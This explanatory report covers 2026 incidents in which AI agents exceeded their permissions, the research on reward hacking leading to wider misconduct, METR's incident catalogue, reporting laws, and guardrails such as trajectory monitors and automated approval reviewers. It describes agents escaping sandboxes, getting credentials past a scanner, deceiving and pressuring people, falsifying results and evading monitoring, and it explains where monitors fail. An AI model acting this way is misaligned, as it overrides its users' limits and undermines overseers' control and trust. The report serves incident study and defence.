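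### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can also start to behave badly in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had not yet had safety training, taught it about possible hacks, and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production. It learned to hack, as they expected. According to the Anthropic summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model picked up other bad behaviour "at the exact point" when it learned to hack. It considered malicious goals, cooperated with people who meant harm, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research.

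Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. This is probably because a model that hacks against its developers' wishes learns that it is a rule-breaker in general, and it doesn't learn this if hacking is allowed.

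Jose and Stastny found the same effect in their Llama experiment and also tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses, then trained the model on them before letting it learn to hack. They tested for misconduct with simulated conversations and two scenarios that tempted the model to do wrong. In one scenario, a trading assistant could gain influence by inventing a regulatory violation and blaming it on a colleague.

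The documents seemed to work at first. The model's answers described hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after learning to hack, the model behaved worse than hacking models that had not been given the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the researchers' combined scale, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other hacking models. Inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that had never hacked. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override a link the model had already learned between hacking and bad behaviour. When they used documents to connect hacking with particular ethical views that the model did not already link to it, the hacking model did adopt those views.

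These results are not settled. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny's own experiment used a single older model, a short training run and heavy hints about how to hack. Reading about hacking can also change how much a model hacks. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Nathan Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease hacking.

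Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that its goals included preserving itself or sabotaging research. Its goal seemed to be a high score on the task in front of it, which resembles the 2026 incidents more closely than the earlier model's malicious goals do.

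Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It had deliberately trained one version of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack, and that version attacked the simulated company in 38 percent of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did so in any run. This is the clearest evidence so far that learning to cheat in training can lead to such an attack. However, one of those ordinary models, Mythos 5, had already attacked real organisations, so a model's good behaviour in this simulation is not much reassurance.

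### What Anthropic found in its own incidents

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim that Claude had simply believed its targets were simulated, and instead attributed Claude's behavior to two tendencies. Anthropic calls the first *biased reasoning*, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The second is *recklessness*, in which the model keeps trying to complete the task even when this could do harm.

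The phrase "motivated reasoning", which also appears in the assessment, came from the research model itself. Researchers suggested to the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of the real internet, and asked whether this was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time, and in 28 percent of its answers it also concluded that the internet was real. These admissions are weak evidence by themselves, because the question was leading.

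In more informative experiments, researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its malicious package and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model then said it was real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when it was told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 percent of replays. So a belief that everything was simulated can't have been the main reason for its behavior.

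Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's website about 69 percent of the time. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and what remained was mostly harmless reading of pages. An explicit ban from the operator cut the rate to zero. The two models had broken into real systems for different reasons, and more hints that the target was real would not have stopped either one, but a clear and recent statement of what was off limits worked on both.

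Training may explain why two of the models so readily assumed they were in a simulation. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real has usually been right to assume it isn't. Anthropic finds it worrying that a model would treat that assumption as permission to do damage, especially since the model may not be able to tell a simulation from a real system.

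Claude models graded most of the results in these experiments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. More generally, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) calls for more rigorous methods in research into AI "scheming", which it compares with attempts, from the 1960s onwards, to show that apes could learn human language. Anthropic's July explanation is an example of what can go wrong without such methods.

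### Did the agents just do what people asked?

Melanie Mitchell and Marius Hobbhahn disagree about how much to blame the models, and they also explain the behaviour differently. Mitchell told Scientific American that it stems from the much older problem of reward hacking. In the hacking tests, people had built agents to find exploits and put them in environments that were flawed or deliberately permissive. She is more worried about people who equip capable agents to do harm on purpose.

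Hobbhahn thinks the behaviour may be hard to eliminate, since it has appeared at several developers, which suggests it is more than a quirk of one company's training. He says the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable, but that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it".

An order to hack explains part of what happened. Opus 4.7 mostly left the real company alone once it learned that access was forbidden, as one would expect of an agent that thought it was following orders. But such an order leaves a model's other rules in place, and Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a volunteer. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* observes that the agents in the British test were doing what people had asked, since it was a test of cyberattack skills, but also that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, says it should "basically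 never directly lie or actively deceive".

The cases that began with ordinary work are a better test of the two views. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to hack when they filled in a spreadsheet, looked for a protein file or researched medical spending, so Mitchell's remark that models hack when asked to doesn't explain every case. But her comparison with reward hacking fits these cases well, and so does her emphasis on human decisions, since OpenAI had set the spreadsheet task without providing the internet access it needed.

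Some agents try to get round a limit by pressuring a person rather than exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic (2026) cites an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer who maintains the program rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision.

Evidence from ordinary cases supports Hobbhahn's claim that agents take unauthorised routes when these look useful. The evidence is mixed for his claim that developers can't get rid of the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's impossible engineering tasks, so training can evidently reduce the behaviour a good deal. But in simulated hacking exercises with no permitted solution, it did something severely harmful in 33 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. Those rates probably overstate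 how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.1 also misbehaved only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own sandbox experiment makes this less certain, because Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in more than half of the runs without being told to carry one out. The tasks in that experiment were designed to be impossible, and Anthropic says it does not know how often its customers set impossible tasks or leave it unclear what an agent is allowed to do.

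## How are these discoveries noticed and recorded?

Agents rarely report what they have found. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tell a human about it. In the 2026 cases, the discovery came instead from automated monitors, security staff, users, victims or people searching old runs, and each source revealed a different part of what had happened.

### Who notices

An automated monitor, often another AI model, can review an agent's actions as they happen and sometimes block one before it does harm. Security alerts come from more ordinary tools that monitor networks and accounts. One such alert exposed the agents in the British test when data left a machine through Tor. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let ExploitGym continue after the 27 June alert.

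Users notice obvious damage, such as PocketOS losing its production database, but they rarely notice a problem when the work looks plausible. Victims don't reliably notice either. Hugging Face found its intruders. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not known that Claude had broken in.

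Some discoveries are accidental. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in early July, an outage led OpenAI to discover that its package server had been compromised. The agents might have kept their access for longer if they had used the server less.

Developers can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time by searching old runs, provided they kept the transcripts and know what to look for. Even then, a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's July search missed the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6.

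### What the logs hold and what they miss

Investigators usually have to combine several kinds of record, because each leaves something out.

| Record | What it holds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The commands an agent ran and the results it received | What background programs did afterwards |
| Chain of thought | The agent's reasons, as it wrote them | Anything it did not write down |
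| Network logs | Which machines connected, when, and how much data moved | The purpose, and often the content |
| Identity logs | Which account or credential gave access to what | Which agent was using a shared credential |

The chain of thought is the only one of these records that includes the agent's reasons. Axios quotes a slide from OpenAI's August presentation at the Black Hat security conference, in which an agent discovers how much its account can do: "Holy shit reader is ADMIN?" A network log of the same moment would contain only a request and a reply. But the written reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic detected signs of concealment inside Mythos Preview that did not appear in the model's text.

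Identity logs were of limited use in the OpenAI case because so many sandboxes shared one credential for the package server. Similarly, Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the intruders' actions but did not know whose agents were responsible.

Even a large set of transcripts can have gaps. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because a machine had reset and wiped its recent history. Some also contained results that agents had falsified.

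To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looked for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the package server, so they could have altered the messages. The investigators think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

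### What an incident record should contain

Logs are raw material. Somebody who was not there, such as the engineer who has to prevent a repeat, needs a short account that puts the facts in order. For the agent with the sales report, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Fill in the quarterly report from the spreadsheet on the shared drive |
| Limit | The agent's account had no access to that folder |
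| Action | It read the figures from an open nightly backup |
| Stated reason | "The backup is readable, so I can use it" |
| Harm | It saw salary data in the same backup; nothing left the company |
| Root cause | Missing permission for the task, open backup, no instruction to stop and ask |
| Fix | Close the backup, grant access to the one file, repeat the task to check |

Readers need the limit field to tell overreach from a misunderstanding, so it should give the exact instruction or refusal the agent met, and when. The reason should be labelled "stated" because it records what the agent wrote, which may differ from what caused the action. It also helps to note whether the agent gave the reason beforehand or, like the agent at PocketOS, when asked afterwards. Most incidents have several root causes, and an entry that blames only the model or only the open backup will lead to an incomplete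 fix.

In July, METR urged companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators should establish which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then look for the training that produced the behaviour and assess whether the developer's remedy addresses it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

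### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

The nearest thing to a public register is the catalogue METR began for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026. The catalogue contained 44 incidents as of June 2026. METR includes only incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents that METR had an AI agent search. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (13 involving Mythos Preview, seven Claude Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6) and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies gave METR the remaining two incidents on condition of anonymity.

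METR scores each incident on two four-tier scales. One measures the extent of the overreach, and the other measures deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

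An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident within its tier. For overreach, it estimates how hard the same action would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably. Seven of the incidents involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself. METR publishes the grader's instructions and the individual scores, so others can check whether this affected the scoring.

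Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR also marks the incidents that came close to what a minimal "rogue deployment" would require, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. It thinks these agents were far from able to keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down.

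In the catalogued incidents, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied," but many of the agents in this report ran without such monitoring. An agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue, so the finding can't rule out incidents that nobody caught.

Companies may have missed or withheld more severe cases, and METR acknowledges that public descriptions are often too brief to grade with confidence. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, but included only those that looked most interesting after a quick review. The catalogue is a good source of examples, but it is not a sound basis for calculating how often agents misbehave or for ranking developers.

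### How the Artifactory flaws became public

When an agent finds a flaw in widely used software, the flaw can be recorded through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which is much older than these agents. The programme gives each disclosed flaw a number so that the maker, its customers and security agencies know they are discussing the same one. Some companies are allowed to number flaws in their own products, including JFrog, which makes the Artifactory package server.

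OpenAI first reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July. On 27 July, JFrog released a corrected version of Artifactory, 7.161.15, and published the details. Accounts differ on how many flaws OpenAI found. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) gives the number as nine, while the programmer and blogger Simon Willison counts eight that JFrog credits to OpenAI's staff.

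JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists nine flaws fixed in version 7.161.15. OpenAI is credited with finding eight of them. Uri Katz of the security company Oligo found the other, which is described in JFrog's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026). OpenAI's total across all releases is at least ten. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, an article on the news site it-daily, names another flaw that JFrog published the same day but had fixed in an earlier version, and Lutra Security's *Private Release Bundle versions may be disclosed under specific configurations* (2026) reproduces the record of one from 12 August.

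A CVE record helps administrators identify which versions to replace, but it is a poor record of what an agent did. JFrog's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) credits Matthew Bryant of OpenAI, does not mention a model, and lists the discovery method as "unknown". The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that day listing known exploitation as "none". The agents may never have used this flaw, or the note may not take the incident into account.

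According to it-daily, neither company had confirmed which of the published flaws the agents exploited. The published flaw most like the June flaw in how the server renewed credentials is CVE-2026-65616, which let ordinary users obtain an administrator's token. JFrog also published it on 27 July, but it is not among the nine.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents the episode as an example of fast patching. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event and that JFrog's cloud customers were already protected. Companies that run their own copies of the software got version 7.161.15 three weeks after OpenAI's first report. Comparing these two delays may be unfair to JFrog, because OpenAI's agents found further flaws later in July and some fixes had appeared in earlier versions. The public records don't show when OpenAI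 reported each flaw, so outsiders can't work out how long each one went unpatched.

Publication spread the warning. By 31 July the Dutch national cybersecurity centre had issued an advisory, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), that linked to OpenAI's page about the incident. JFrog published 43 Artifactory advisories between 27 July and 28 August, compared with 20 listed for the previous four and a half years. The last of the 43 was for a critical flaw that could let a stranger with network access become an administrator under the default settings. The increase may be due to AI models, to human researchers drawn by the publicity, or to JFrog looking harder at its own product, but the advisories alone aren't enough to tell which.

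JFrog has since moved detailed release notes for self-hosted customers behind a login. When it fixed several high-severity flaws on 26 October, it withheld their CVE numbers until it had finished a disclosure review. This gives customers time to upgrade before attackers learn what to look for, but it also leaves outsiders with less to check for a while.

### An investigation on the developer's terms

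JFrog's advisories describe the software. The main source on the agents' behaviour, besides OpenAI, is the investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. The terms of that investigation limited what they could find out.

OpenAI offered the researchers two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July. It then invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, for a total of six days. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at the usual prices. OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2026).

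OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test itself. OpenAI asked for the last question. The researchers were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or remedies, the full extent of the break-in, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

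This investigation was partial by the standards of METR's own proposal, published the day before the agreement. It covered what the agents did but largely did not look for causes in training.

Wijk and colleagues started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They say the extra time and data from the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

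OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the published report paraphrases some of the rest. It also cut some context about how the research model was trained and used. The researchers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

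The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers could also be too sympathetic. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The researchers saw no sign that either reader was lying, but admit they might not have noticed if one had been. They also say they could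 not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI help.

Critics argued that the word "independent" was too generous. OpenAI set the period and agreed on the questions, could edit the result, and will decide whether to invite the same people next time. Some called it unacceptable to use GPT-5.6 Sol in a case where copies of it had colluded. Others wanted a law giving neutral investigators the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

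Wijk and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They write that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging other developers from letting researchers in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

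The investigators deserve credit for that disclosure, but it supports the critics' main point, since investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be tactful. Their report is still more useful than a company account alone. It gives a different main motive for the attack from the one OpenAI stressed, and describes its own weaknesses in enough detail for readers to discount particular claims. The precedent will be more useful if the next developer grants access to the model and its training data.

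### What the law requires developers to report

Three laws aimed at advanced AI contain a duty to report incidents, but each sets a high threshold.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four types of critical incident require actual harm. The first is death or bodily injury caused by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the second is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more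 than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth type of incident, which does not require a victim, is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A purely internal incident can therefore be reportable in California, but only if it meets all of these conditions. An agent using someone else's password or deleting a database would not normally qualify.

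Even the Hugging Face attack, which had an outside victim, may fall outside the law on a plain reading. Nobody was hurt. The agents did falsify records, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls and how much catastrophic risk the episode showed. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are not incident reports.

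New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. But legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, so it leaves much the same gap for internal incidents.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. An incident counts as serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until at least December 2027.

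The European definition requires one of these harms, whether the victim is inside or outside the company, so an escape that staff contain in time would not usually count. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether it applies to OpenAI's unreleased research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a five-day deadline for a first report when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

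## How does a recorded failure become a guardrail?

An incident record prevents a repeat only if somebody uses it to change the software, the agent's permissions, the model or the way staff respond. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) follows one case from failure to repair, involving an unreleased model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

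OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's usual pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behavior.

### An hour to get out of the sandbox

One of the model's tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement to the training method. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then opened a public pull request.

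The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it kept trying after the sandbox blocked it, when it could have posted to Slack and mentioned the problem. Earlier models had given up on the pull request at this point. OpenAI closed the request quickly but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

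In another run, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked a credential, the model got it past the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was working around the scanner.

Anyone reading the trajectory would have known what the model was doing, but the scanner only looked for credentials. OpenAI concludes that steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. It also warns that a model working for long enough can learn what an approval system overlooks.

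### From the pause to the restart

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards around it. OpenAI also used the failures to write incident-derived evaluations, which test whether a model repeats a past failure. For the sales report, a developer might recreate the locked folder and the open backup, give the task to a revised model many times and count how often it reads the backup.

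OpenAI says such tests should resemble real work in length as well as content. A model that stays within a limit for ten minutes may break it after an hour of failed attempts. OpenAI also found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, though it gives no figures for the improvement. This matters because a model can learn to pass a particular test without changing what it does elsewhere.

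The company also trained the new model to retain instructions during long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering them. The new model then stayed within its limits for longer. Anthropic saw a similar problem in Mythos 5, where a reminder of the task's limits soon lost much of its effect.

OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. In the sales report example, opening a backup folder is ordinary on its own, but it looks suspicious if the agent was denied access to the original and then spent twenty minutes searching for another copy. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. However, the user wants the task finished and may not know whether the agent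 has touched a colleague's files.

OpenAI therefore also made long sessions easier to inspect. Users can now see what actions the model took and where the monitor intervened.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

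- The model started a second coding session with looser restrictions than it needed.
- When something it had been using disappeared, the model explored other live machines belonging to its user. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to enter machines belonging to other employees, and had no good reason for doing so.
- When its commands stopped responding, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

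"Low severity" fits the outcomes of these cases better than the behaviour. In the second case, the model failed only because it could not get in, and the third could have destroyed work if the machine had been responding normally.

OpenAI doesn't publish the number of replays, the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught or the number of harmless actions they interrupted. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 30 percent to 50 or from 30 to 95. In the replays, the model did not always attempt the same thing again, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI could not recreate each environment exactly. A replay without an incident may therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

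After the replays, OpenAI restored limited access to the model. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI designed the first version of the safeguards to be cautious, so it interrupted users often, and the company has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. On the day OpenAI published this account, its staff found evidence that other agents had attacked Hugging Face from a test that ran without many of the usual guardrails.

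### Six things a guardrail can change

Developers combined several kinds of guardrail in response to the long-horizon model. They differ in what they change, and so in what they can stop. The table applies each kind to the agent that reads sales figures from an open backup.

| What changes | In the sales report case | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw itself | Close the backup to ordinary accounts | Anyone's use of that route | Use of a different route |
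| The agent's access | Let the account open only the files it needs | Damage beyond the account's reach | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Approval of single actions | Require a yes before the agent opens a new folder | A step that is visibly risky | Harm built up from steps that look harmless |
| Oversight of trajectories | Pause the agent after repeated attempts to get the blocked figures | A pattern spread over many steps | Harm done before the pattern is clear |
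| The model's training | Reward the agent for reporting the missing file | Attempts in any setting, including unmonitored ones | Every attempt, since training only makes them rarer |
| People's duty to respond | Name someone who must stop the agent after an alert | Further harm once an alert arrives | Anything that raises no alert |

Fixing the flaw is the most dependable of these measures where it applies, because it works regardless of what the agent intends or whether anybody is watching. It is also the narrowest, because it blocks only the flaw that was fixed. After OpenAI repaired its package server, agents soon found another way through it.

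Restricting access can limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it restricts Codex when its staff use it. A sandbox sets where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. The network policy allows expected websites, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's secure store. Administrators can lock the most important settings so that users cannot loosen them.

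But an agent needs some access to be useful, and it can use whatever access remains as a way out, as happened with the package server. Requiring approval for single actions helps by checking what the agent does with its access, but an agent can get past a check that looks for only one thing, as with the scanner in OpenAI's second case. A trajectory monitor has more context but needs time to accumulate it, and an agent can delete a database in seconds.

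Only training reduces the number of attempts. It works even where a developer forgot to install a monitor, but its effect can vary between settings, as Anthropic's mixed results with Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

Monitoring is wasted if people dismiss the alerts, as happened at OpenAI with the ExploitGym alert of 27 June, when staff seem to have treated uncertainty as a reason to carry on. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the most serious alerts from its monitors now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and is deciding who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

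### Automated approval in Codex

Many coding agents ask the user before doing anything risky, but this protects users only if they read the questions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of OpenAI's Codex switched to a mode without restrictions, and some approved commands they did not understand. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had written a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", even though a Python program can do almost anything on a computer.

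OpenAI released auto-review in April 2026 to replace most of these questions. Codex still works inside a sandbox, and actions the sandbox allows run without review. If an action would go outside the sandbox, such as contacting a blocked website, a second agent decides whether to allow it. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees the request and a shortened transcript, including the user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant actions and results. It does not see the agent's private chain of thought.

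Trębacz and colleagues gave approval to a separate reviewer because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. In their illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and stops and asks the user after the other three. Without auto-review, all 720 actions would have interrupted somebody.

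When the reviewer rejects an action, it gives a reason. Codex is instructed not to seek the same result through a workaround. It must either find a safer way or ask the user. Three rejections in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. A user who disagrees with a rejection can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still reject it.

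Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve. The result is weaker evidence that its approvals were correct, since some of those users may have approved requests without checking them.

The safety figures come from largely synthetic tests, because ordinary work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to measure. Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review denied 90.3 percent of cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative. For prompt injection, the rate was 99.3 percent across three types of attack, but fell to 90.2 percent when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block. They do not give the number of cases behind any of these percentages.

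OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating auto-review as a guarantee. A model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review does not monitor. If routine requests constantly reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends that teams correct the sandbox's limits first, "instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy escalations forever."

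### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built a similar system partly from its own record of failures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project's code) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. Each time, the model had taken more initiative than the user intended.

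The log helped Anthropic decide what auto mode should block. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to someone else. It also blocks an agent that searches for other credentials after a login fails, or that repeats a rejected operation with the safety check turned off.

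Actions that only read information go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can normally undo. A classifier, itself a Claude model, reviews all other actions. Unlike OpenAI's reviewer, it sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the results of the agent's actions because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a detail the agent looked up, such as a job number, from one it invented.

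An agent can also hand work to a helper agent. The first agent's request looks to the helper like an instruction from the user, so the classifier checks the request before the helper receives it. The classifier then reviews the helper's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees' agents, real cases of agents going too far, and synthetic attempts to send data outside.

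| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

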